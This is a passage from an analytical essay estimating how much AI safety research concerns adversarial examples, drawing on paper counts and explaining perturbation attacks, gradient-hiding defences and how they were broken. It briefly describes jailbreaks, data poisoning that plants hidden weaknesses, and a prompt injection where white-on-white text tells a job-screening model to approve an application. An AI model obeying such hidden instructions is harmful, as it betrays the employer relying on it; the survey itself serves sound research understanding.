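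Whether the popular figure of a few percent is accurate therefore depends on whether one looks at the top machine learning venues or at all AI research. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* estimated that about 2% of papers at the top venues concerned safety. That was reasonable when it appeared in 2023, when both narrow counts were 1.5%, but it is now out of date by a factor of three or four. For all AI research, the newest figure is ETO's share of nearly 3% for 2019 to 2024, and that average is weak evidence about 2025 or 2026.

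### Safety research outside the main conferences

The Tracker's creators warn that much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. They regard their count as a measure of how far safety has become part of machine learning research, not as a survey of the safety field. Silva also left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. This may have excluded much safety work, because researchers often present tests for dangerous behaviour as benchmarks.

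Leaving out a type of publication makes the safety share too low only if safety researchers bypass the main conferences more often than other AI researchers do. Most AI researchers also write preprints and workshop papers, and if 6% of workshop papers were about safety, adding them to a collection with a 6% safety share would not change the share. Safety researchers plausibly do bypass the main conferences more often, since a university researcher usually needs conference papers to advance, while someone at a safety nonprofit may reach colleagues faster with a forum post.

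*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of safety papers collected from anywhere. It now holds close to 4,000, compared with about 2,300 that the Tracker found at its three conferences over roughly the same years. The database's creator started with about 350 known safety papers and gathered roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the ones it was confident were about safety. The two counts use different judgements of what qualifies as safety, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much the conferences miss.

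The creator of this database says that it underrepresents blog posts and other work outside the usual preprint servers, and that the choice of the first 350 papers biases the rest. One reader pointed out that it lacked papers from *Distill*, an online journal known for interpretability research. The database also can't be used to calculate the share of AI research that is about safety, because it has no comparable set of AI papers on other subjects.

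Conference papers also give a skewed picture of who does the work. The Tracker's creators searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and found such links in about 600 papers. The links appeared in 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019, but in only 150 of 954 in 2026. The listed organisations now produce many more papers than in 2019, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth. The creators estimate they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which is far too few to reverse the trend.

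### Counts of AI companies' own research

Companies that build advanced AI publish some of their research at these conferences. The Tracker found at least one author from Google DeepMind on 107 safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates what share of each company's research is about safety and how that share has changed. A language model judged from the titles alone whether each of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication list was about safety.

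The share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and seemed to rise slightly at DeepMind. Finke had expected Anthropic to stand out because of its reputation for caution, but concluded that someone taking a fresh look at recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. The statistical uncertainty is large, though, and the companies' ranges overlap or nearly do. Finke also cautions that posts on a company's front page and entries in a list of papers are very different things to count.

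Readers of Finke's post raised problems more serious than the sample size. Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched, so part of the decline in its safety share may come from where it publishes. DeepMind publishes many papers that use AI for science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't mean it neglects the safety of its language models. Another reader argued that public data can't answer the question, because companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models.

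An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), found 80 safety papers from the same three companies between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them by approach. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving the use of human feedback in training. The study did not count the companies' other research, so it does not give safety's share of the total. It also included only work on developing safe systems, so it covers only research that applies before a system's release, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes.

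Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have reasons to keep safety research private as well. A technique that makes a model safer may be valuable to competitors because it also makes the model more useful, and details of a defence can help people get around it. Safety's share of published research could therefore be higher or lower than its share of all research. If a company published half of its safety research and a tenth of everything else, a true safety share of 10% would look like 36%. If those rates were reversed, it would look like 2%.

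## What an adversarial example is, and what it is not

The term "adversarial example" has a broad meaning and a narrow one, and the complaint that these attacks are implausible is mostly about the narrow one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the broad meaning, which covers any input designed to make a model err, such as an email in which a spammer writes "m0rtgage" so that a filter won't recognise the word. In the narrow sense, the attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and changes it only slightly. For example, someone might make each pixel in a photograph of a panda a little brighter or darker, so that a person still sees a panda but the model labels it as another animal.

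Most papers use the restricted sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, defines an adversarial example as the result of slightly perturbing a real, natural input. "Perturbation attack" is a clearer name for this kind. The wide sense covers all perturbation attacks and many other adversarial examples, such as image spam. Some spammers get past the filter by putting their advertisement in a picture, which is not a perturbation attack because they compose the picture from scratch instead of altering an existing one.

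Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom that an attacker might have:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker may change the input visibly but must keep its content, like a pirate who crops a boxing broadcast to get it past a copyright detector.
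- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may use anything that looks or sounds genuine, such as a good disguise in front of a face-recognition camera.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may use anything that does a certain job. Spam has to advertise something, and malware has to run.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may use anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

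The restricted definition comes closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, which gives the attacker the least freedom.

### Where the restricted definition came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" while studying odd behaviour in neural networks, without a security purpose. They applied it to misclassified images made with an "imperceptible non-random perturbation to a test image". Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, quote that phrase and note that the term's meaning later broadened. Attacks on machine-learning models are older than the term, and researchers had published work on fooling spam filters by 2004.

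The new finding was how little an image had to change to fool a model. Szegedy and colleagues could reliably find such changes, and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the changes were too small for people to see. The same altered image often fooled other models, including ones with a different design or different training images. This property, called transfer, matters for security because an attacker can prepare adversarial examples on one model and use them against another.

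*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples work because neural networks behave too linearly. Some researchers had guessed the opposite, that the networks were so nonlinear that their outputs could jump erratically between similar inputs. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Engineers build neural networks largely from parts that behave this way because such networks are easier to train. When an input has many values, tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction.

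If that explanation was right, a crude attack ought to work. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the model's error. They then moved every value by the same amount in the direction that increased the error, in a single step. Under this attack, called the fast gradient sign method, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A stronger network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were visible, at a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such images easily.

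Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. It cut the stronger network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

The linear explanation was influential but did not settle why adversarial examples exist. By 2018, Tanay and colleagues saw a consensus forming that the cause had more to do with models generalising poorly from their training data. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the field still struggles to fully understand why these weaknesses exist.

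The restricted definition probably caught on because it makes testing easy. If a change is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so a program can test a model on any number of altered images without a person looking at them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper used small perturbations as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

### The standard rules

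Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, though many did not state them clearly. The attacker receives an input x, drawn at random from the data, whose correct label is y. The attacker may add a change δ (delta) to it, provided that the size of the change, ‖δ‖, is no more than a limit ε (epsilon). The aim is to make the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer, as large as possible:

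maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The defender chooses a model, and the attacker then tailors the change in the input to that model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

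The size of a change depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring it. Three are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that the attacker changed.

If an attacker changes only two values, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4, an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ0 norm of 2. A common limit for small images is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker change every value by up to 8.

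None of these norms matches human perception well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that it changes most images by a large amount in any of these norms. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original in the ℓ2 norm even though one looks almost untouched and the other badly damaged.

The usual measure of success for a defence is robust accuracy:

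robust accuracy = share of test inputs for which f(x + δ) = y

Here f(x + δ) is the label the model gives after the attacker has made the most damaging change allowed. (Gilmer and colleagues instead measure the error rate under attack.) Clean accuracy is the share of inputs the model labels correctly when there is no attack. Robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker may choose to change nothing. Robust accuracy is an average over many inputs, so a high figure does not guarantee that any particular input is safe.

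### Why many tiny changes add up

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values for each pixel, or 3,072 input values in all. Suppose that a linear model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". For simplicity, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The limit ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

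An attacker who wants to lower the score reduces every value that has a positive weight by 0.031 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but there are 3,072 of them and none cancels another:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

An image that scored 0.5, which the model called a cat, now scores −0.46, and the model calls it a dog.

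If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each value to decide whether to raise or lower it, about half of the changes push the score up and half push it down. They don't cancel exactly, because in 3,072 coin tosses the gap between heads and tails is typically about √3,072, or 55. So the score typically moves by about 55 × 0.0003, or 0.017, and the image is still classified as a cat.

The best perturbation thus has about 55 times the effect of a random one, although both change every value by the same amount. The ratio is the square root of the number of input values, because the effect of coordinated changes grows in proportion to that number, while the effect of random changes grows only in proportion to its square root. The ratio would be about 3.5 with 12 input values, and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. This is why a model can tolerate a lot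 of random noise and still fail under a much fainter calculated change. It also helps explain why training on noise did so little in the 2014 experiments, since random noise almost never points in a damaging direction.

The calculation is exact only for a linear model. In a deep network, the most damaging direction differs from image to image and shifts as the image is altered. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recalculate the direction after each one, and bring the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

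### Why defences looked stronger than they were

For most models, nobody can calculate the most damaging change exactly, so researchers run an attack and report how often it succeeds. If the attack misses a change that would have worked, the measured robust accuracy is too high, so a weak attack can make a poor defence look excellent. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers showed to be weaker than originally reported.

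One of the three, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), examined nine defences from one year's ICLR conference. Seven of them relied on hiding the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to decide which way to change each input value. Hiding the gradient makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

Some of these defences cleaned up each image before the model classified it, using a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran this step as usual to get the model's output, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when they calculated the gradient. This approximation worked because a cleaned image looks much like the original. Other defences altered each image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. They defeated six of the seven defences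 completely and one partly, within the limits the defenders had set. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when used alone.

Defenders also have the harder task, because they have to show that no attack can succeed. As Athalye and colleagues note, one successful attack is enough to refute a defence. Some test results are clear signs that the attack was too weak. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since they could replace the whole image. Someone who knows the model's weights should do at least as well as someone who doesn't. Gilmer and colleagues call the reverse result "hardness inversion" and treat it as evidence of an incomplete test.

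Adversarial training held up better than most defences. A version by Madry and colleagues, which trains a model on the strongest perturbations that a many-step attack can find, kept 47% accuracy when Athalye and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes.

### The best results on RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard tests every defence with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, so that the results are comparable. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that in a large study AutoAttack was more demanding than almost all of the original evaluations. The leaderboard also accepts only certain kinds of model.

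In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under the 8/255 limit. The best defence reached 65.9% robust accuracy, and Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training reached 44.0%. Four other defences scored below 2%.

The best results have improved since then, but not to anywhere near the accuracy of ordinary models on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives these figures for the most robust model in each category:

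| Test images | Limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

With the 8/255 limit, the best CIFAR-10 model gets about a quarter of images wrong under attack, compared with 6.4% without an attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers may have stopped submitting entries or moved on to other problems. Rando and colleagues say the field has shifted towards language models, and they describe robustness to small perturbations as still largely unsolved.

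Making a model robust also makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the category. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss was 4 to 14 points.

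A model that scores well under the standard rules may still fail against other attacks. In 2018, nobody had yet defeated Madry and colleagues' MNIST model within the ℓ∞ limit it was trained to withstand. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and changed the background pixels by any amount, leaving the digit alone. A person could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle often fooled the model too, after a median of six tries.

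### How other attacks and failures differ

Researchers and journalists sometimes lump perturbation attacks together with other ways in which AI systems fail. The two definitions sort the main ones as follows:

| Attack or failure | What happens | Wide definition | Restricted definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | An attacker makes a small, bounded change to a given input | Yes | Yes |
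| Physical patch | An attacker puts a sticker or other object where a camera will see it | Yes | Usually not |
| Data poisoning | An attacker tampers with a model's training data | No | No |
| Model theft | An attacker copies a model, for example by collecting its outputs | No | No |
| Jailbreak | A user gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse | Yes | Usually not |
| Prompt injection | An attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads | Yes | Usually not |
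| Natural distribution shift | A model meets conditions unlike its training data, with no attacker involved | No | No |

Each of these categories has borderline cases. A sticker on a stop sign is plainly visible, and it may completely change the pixels it covers. Gilmer and colleagues say that such an attack fits the standard rules only if its size is measured by the number of pixels changed (the ℓ0 norm), which is fairly small. The attacker also has much less control than the standard rules assume, because the camera's angle and the light vary.

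Data poisoning happens before or during training, but it can set up a later perturbation attack. Tanay and colleagues showed that tampering with as little as 0.1% of the training data could make a CIFAR-10 model vulnerable to a faint signal of the attacker's choosing. Adding that signal to an image is a small perturbation that makes the model err, so it meets the restricted definition, even though the attacker planted the weakness it exploits.

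Stealing a copy of a model does not make the model err. But because adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another, someone who copied a company's spam filter could test thousands of messages on the copy and then send the company only those that got through. This transfer is unreliable, though. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained network fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

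Jailbreaks differ from perturbation attacks in two main ways, according to Rando and colleagues. Researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, so there is no original input and no limit ε. A language model also has no single task with a right answer, so someone has to judge whether its output is harmful. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage may get harmful text back without having exposed any new weakness. Automated attacks outdid people on image classifiers, but as of 2025 people were still better at finding the worst inputs for language models. A count of adversarial example papers that includes jailbreaks will therefore be larger and cover quite different work.

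An attack can be both a jailbreak and a perturbation attack. For example, an invisible change to a photograph might get a chatbot that accepts pictures to answer a question it would otherwise refuse.

In a typical prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model in ordinary language, and the model mistakenly treats the text as a command. But a prompt injection can also be very close to the restricted definition. Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, and an applicant adds a line in white text on a white background telling the model to approve the application. The applicant has taken a real document and caused a wrong label with a small change that people won't see. The differences are that the applicant chose the starting document, and that the change works through its meaning instead of through thousands of tiny numerical changes.

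An adversarial example may differ from natural distribution shift only in someone's intentions. A self-driving car might brake for a pedestrian whose T-shirt has a stop sign printed on it. The image is an adversarial example in the wide sense if the pedestrian wore the shirt to stop cars, but just an unusual input if they wore it because they like it. Gilmer and colleagues also collected pictures that people had used to fool a phone app that detects hot dogs. Some showed unaltered everyday objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. Whether those pictures are adversarial examples depends on whether choosing an input counts as designing it.

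## How much of safety research concerns adversarial examples

About a quarter of the papers in each of the two narrow counts are about attacking AI systems or making them withstand attacks. Under a broad definition the share is less certain, and the evidence supports anything from a tenth to a little under half. So under either definition, most safety research does not concern adversarial examples. The claim that most of it does was closer to the truth around 2021, when it was true of one part of the field.

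### What the narrow counts contain

The Tracker sorted its safety papers into 17 subjects. Silva used the same 17 names and added two subjects, one for audits and one for tests of how harmful or trustworthy a model is. Each paper has one main subject.

| Main subject | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
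| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| All other subjects | 166 (7.1%) | 209 (9.6%) |
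| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to work correctly on adversarial examples. Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by searching for inputs or situations that make it behave harmfully. Alignment training teaches a model to behave as people intend. Safeguards are protections such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, and scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

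The share for adversarial robustness is more than twice as high in the Tracker as in Silva's count, while for red-teaming Silva's share is the higher one. Yet the two subjects together come to 584 papers in the Tracker (25.1%) and 549 in Silva's count (25.2%). If Silva had split those 549 papers in the same proportions as the Tracker, adversarial robustness would have had 280 of them, or 12.8%, exactly the Tracker's figure. The disagreement is all about where one label ends and the other begins. (The match at 25% is weak evidence, given how much the two counts overlap.)

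Red-teaming is hard to separate from work on adversarial robustness because the same study can be described as either. Suppose researchers write a program that finds strings of nonsense characters, and adding one of these strings to a forbidden question gets several chatbots to answer it. They could present the program as a red-teaming tool or as proof that chatbots lack adversarial robustness, and a language model that classifies the paper from only its title and abstract will probably follow their wording. Still, about 22% of the abstracts under Silva's red-teaming label mention harm to people, compared with 7% of those under the adversarial robustness label.

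Silva's check on the labels doesn't show how reliably they separate red-teaming from adversarial robustness. The second language model's labels matched the first's on the general group of subjects for 85% of papers, with a kappa of 0.83, but both topics belong to the same group, so mixing them up wouldn't lower that score. The database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* has a similar problem. One reader objected that its "Adversarial Robustness" tag combines several kinds of jailbreak, such as those that use a model's weights and those that don't.

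### From labels to adversarial examples

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are adversarial examples in the broad sense, so both labels count towards the share. A quarter is a reasonable first estimate. It may be too high, because some red-teaming doesn't use inputs designed to cause errors. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot ordinary medical questions and get dangerous advice. The estimate may also be too low, because some safeguards research is about stopping jailbreaks. Including every safeguards paper would raise the share to 33.6% in the Tracker and 30.8% in Silva's count.

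Silva also recorded each paper's methods, separately from its subject, and found that 21.4% of safety papers design attacks. This figure doesn't depend on the border between the two labels. It leaves out papers that only propose a defence but probably includes some attacks that aren't adversarial examples, such as those that extract private training data from a language model. By these figures, adversarial examples make up between a fifth and a third of safety research under a narrow definition.

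The share for perturbation attacks must be much lower, because Silva's rules exclude the image classifiers that most of these attacks target. The rules still include some, such as invisible changes to a picture that get a chatbot to ignore its training. If researchers who study perturbation attacks mostly label their work adversarial robustness, these attacks make up at most 6 to 13% of safety papers. The share is probably well below that, since that label also covers attacks made of ordinary text.

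### Subjects with few papers

The last four named subjects in the table are close to the dangers that people who warn about advanced AI describe. Control research looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its users. Scheming means a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing other aims. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and biorisk research concerns biological weapons and similar threats. These four subjects account for 101 papers in the Tracker (4.3%) and 28 in Silva's count (1.3%).

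Most of the gap comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, with 55 papers in the Tracker and 11 in Silva's count. The Tracker includes 999 papers from 2026, a year that Silva left out, and its creators say that this subject grew from essentially nothing. Silva may also have put some evaluations under the two extra subjects, which contain 104 papers. If a quarter of those had been counted as dangerous-capability evaluations instead, the four subjects' share would have been 2.5%.

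Even so, the Tracker has almost six papers on red-teaming or adversarial robustness for every paper on one of these four subjects, and Silva has almost twenty. Some of the imbalance may arise because evaluations of dangerous capabilities often appear in the reports that companies release with new models, which neither count covers. The counts also don't show whether these subjects deserve more work.

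Evidence from AI systems in real use is scarcer still. Silva found it in 0.8% of safety papers, or about 17, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Another 0.4% of safety papers audited a system, while 93.8% relied on automated measurements, such as the percentage of attacks that succeed on a standard set of questions. Automated measurements can still involve commercial products. For example, a team might try a thousand jailbreaks on a popular chatbot and score the answers automatically, but this wouldn't show which jailbreaks people use on it. An abstract may also leave out a case study that appears later in the paper.

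### The disagreement about 2020 to 2022

The two counts conflict on the early years. According to the Tracker's creators, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's count, interpretability and closely related work already made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020.

That 55.9% is 19 papers out of 34. Another six were about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would behave. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards, alignment training and evaluations together accounted for at most six. Silva warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers. The Tracker's numbers are just as small, with 26 safety papers in 2020 and 105 over the three years. With the papers split among 17 subjects, one subject could have come first in 2020 with seven or eight.

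A few differences in method could therefore explain the conflict. Silva's collection includes three conferences on language processing, and in 2020 researchers in that field were studying what language models learn about grammar and meaning. CSET found a cluster of such papers for its 2022 brief and had trouble deciding which were about interpretability. Some of them probably counted as interpretability under Silva's generous rule, while the Tracker may have classed similar papers as reliability.

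How papers on attacks were classified may also matter. Few researchers were attacking large language models in 2020, so a paper on adversarial robustness from that year was usually about an image classifier. Silva's rules put such a paper in the reliability class. If the Tracker's model counted even five or ten of them as safety research because their abstracts mentioned safety in general terms, that could have put the subject in first place. Someone could check this by reading the model's published reasoning for the 105 papers.

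In Silva's count, interpretability and related work fell to 32.5% of safety papers by 2025, while research on attacking, testing, training or restraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Silva links this rise to the spread of chatbots. By this count, the critics' complaint about too many attack papers fits 2025 better than 2020. The Tracker's account suggests that adversarial robustness used to be more prominent, but even there it was the largest subject in a field of only about 35 papers a year.

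### Adding back attacks on narrow models

Critics of adversarial examples usually have altered photographs in mind, but the narrow counts leave out nearly all research on those. Silva excludes it by rule. The Tracker must leave out most of it too, because 105 safety papers in three years is far too few to include the main body of work on fooling image classifiers.

The best record of research on adversarial examples is an unfiltered list of all papers on the subject, kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (linked from Carlini 2018). The list had more than 1,000 entries in November 2019. It had 13,697 when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

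A research group at Waseda University has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. The classifier scores each new preprint on its words, and the group lists those that score at least 40%. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers, or about 244 a month. Carlini's list grew by at most 182 a month between November 2019 and September 2025. Research on adversarial examples does not seem to be shrinking, although the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the classifier replaced Carlini's own method.

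The new list also includes a good deal of other research. In a test on papers not used to train it, the classifier ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one from outside it 99.8% of the time. But the threshold of 40% admits some papers that the classifier scores as less likely than not to belong. Judging by their titles, about 40 of the 50 highest-scoring papers from August 2026 concern adversarial examples other than jailbreaks and prompt injections, such as patterned objects that fool person detectors in thermal images and malware that evades a scanner. Only about 20 of the next 50 do. The rest are mostly about jailbreaks, prompt injection, or data poisoning, and one is about protecting websites from malicious database commands.

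Neither list says how many of its papers the leading conferences accepted, so the lists can't simply be added to the narrow counts. It is possible, though, to calculate how many papers on narrow models it would take to make adversarial robustness half of the Tracker's total. If N is the number added, it counts towards both adversarial robustness and safety:

(298 + N) / (2,328 + N) = 1/2, so N = 2,328 − (2 × 298) = 1,732

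That is 3.1% of all the papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. If red-teaming also counts as research on adversarial examples, 1,160 papers (2.1%) would be enough. The two lists together have about 16,500 entries, so the conferences would need to have accepted roughly 7 to 10% of them, which is quite possible. Someone who adds attacks on image classifiers to a narrow count could well find that most of the resulting papers are about adversarial examples.

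But that person would have used an inconsistent definition of safety. It would include a paper on fooling a tumour detector with altered pixels, but exclude one on the same detector failing at a new hospital and one on explaining its diagnoses. There is no good reason to include only the first. The broad definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers all three. Silva likewise suggests that readers who prefer a broader definition add the whole reliability class. Doing so would increase both the number of adversarial example papers and the total number of safety papers.

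### Estimates under a broad definition

Carlini's list and ETO's count can be combined for a rough estimate. ETO's figures imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide from 2019 to 2024. To find how many papers Carlini's list has for the same years, one has to remove those from 2025 and those from before 2019:

- The list had 13,697 entries in mid-September 2025.
- At the later rate of 244 a month, about 2,100 of those were from 2025.
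- Up to 1,000 were from before 2019, since the list had only just passed that number in November 2019.

This leaves between 10,600 and 11,600 papers, or 19 to 21% of ETO's total, but the real uncertainty is much larger than that range. If only half of the entries were about adversarial examples, as seems roughly true of the continuation judging by its titles, the share would be 10%. The figure could also be too low, because ETO covers journals and conference proceedings as well as preprints, while the continuation draws only on preprints and Carlini's list probably drew heavily on them too. If ETO's collection had 50% more adversarial example papers than Carlini's list, the share would be about 30%.

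An older estimate comes from the eight clusters in the CSET brief. The last column is the size of each cluster multiplied by Toner and Acharya's estimate of its relevance to safety (give or take 10 percentage points).

| Cluster | Papers | Relevant | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Adversarial examples, data poisoning and planted weaknesses | 967 | 82% | 793 |
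| Testing and verification, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| Interpretability of models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% | 3,028 |
| Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,172 |
| Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% | 1,531 |
| Inferring goals from human behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% | 1,095 |
| People teaching robots | 435 | 62% | 270 |
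| Total | 15,197 | | 12,736 |

The first cluster makes up 33% of the relevant papers (4,230 out of 12,736). If every relevant paper in the next two clusters were also about adversarial examples, the share would be 44%. An appendix to the brief gives lower relevance for the last two clusters, 56% and 59%, which would raise these shares to 34% and 46%. So adversarial examples probably made up between a third and a little under half of the safety research CSET found. Interpretability had nearly as many relevant papers (4,200) as the first cluster.

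Toner and Acharya's choice of keywords probably raised adversarial examples' share. They searched for "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but left out "distributional shift", because researchers use that term in many areas of machine learning. This made their search less likely to find clusters about models failing on unfamiliar data or about bias. A more complete broad count for the same years would have included more papers on other subjects, so adversarial examples would have made up less of it.

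A CSET brief from early 2022 found that 75% of the relevant papers in its three robustness clusters (4,230 out of 5,640) were in a cluster on adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggested, as one possible reading of the figures, that the topic's prestige might have led researchers to neglect related problems. The three clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and began growing rapidly around 2017.

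Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a very different result. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected to 11 influential works on safety. After screening the results, they read the remaining 383 papers and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed. Adversarial attacks came sixth of eight, although the category also included poisoned training data. Noise and outliers came first, a category that included problems such as wrongly labelled training data.

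Adversarial attacks ranked sixth among the kinds of risk, so if each paper counted towards only one kind, they made up at most a sixth of the papers, or about 17%. Their share could be higher if some papers counted towards several kinds.

Adversarial examples make up a smaller share of safety research in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's results than in CSET's, and much of the difference comes from how each selected papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI, along with papers that applied only to one narrow use. A paper that presents a new way to fool image classifiers as a contribution to computer security, or as a puzzle about neural networks, may never mention safety. CSET would have counted it because of the papers it cited and the papers that cited it.

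A figure in the same review could easily give the opposite impression. It shows the most distinctive words in the abstracts, and "adversarial" and "attack" stand out, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take as a sign of strong emphasis on the subject. But the figure gives extra weight to words that are frequent in some papers and rare in the rest. Papers on adversarial attacks repeat those two words constantly, while papers on noisy data share no such vocabulary, so adversarial attacks are more prominent in the figure even though fewer papers study them.

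### When the claim is true

These are the estimates under each definition:

| What counts as safety research | What counts as research on adversarial examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition, 2019–2026 | The adversarial robustness label only | 6–13% |
| Narrow definition, 2019–2026 | All adversarial examples, including jailbreaks | 20–34% |
| Broad definition, 2019–2024 | Papers like those on Carlini's list | 10–30% |
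| CSET's eight clusters, to about 2021 | The main cluster, or all three robustness clusters | 33–46% |
| Narrow definition plus attacks on narrow models | All adversarial examples | Possibly over 50% |
| CSET's robustness clusters, to about 2021 | The main cluster | 75% |

Only the last two rows could support the claim that most safety research concerns adversarial examples. One mixes two definitions, and the other covers robustness rather than safety as a whole. The ranges for the broad definition depend on guesses about what Carlini's list contains and misses, but only a large error could turn 20% into a majority. For a majority, the list would need about 28,000 papers on adversarial examples from 2019 to 2024, and it had fewer than half that number in total.

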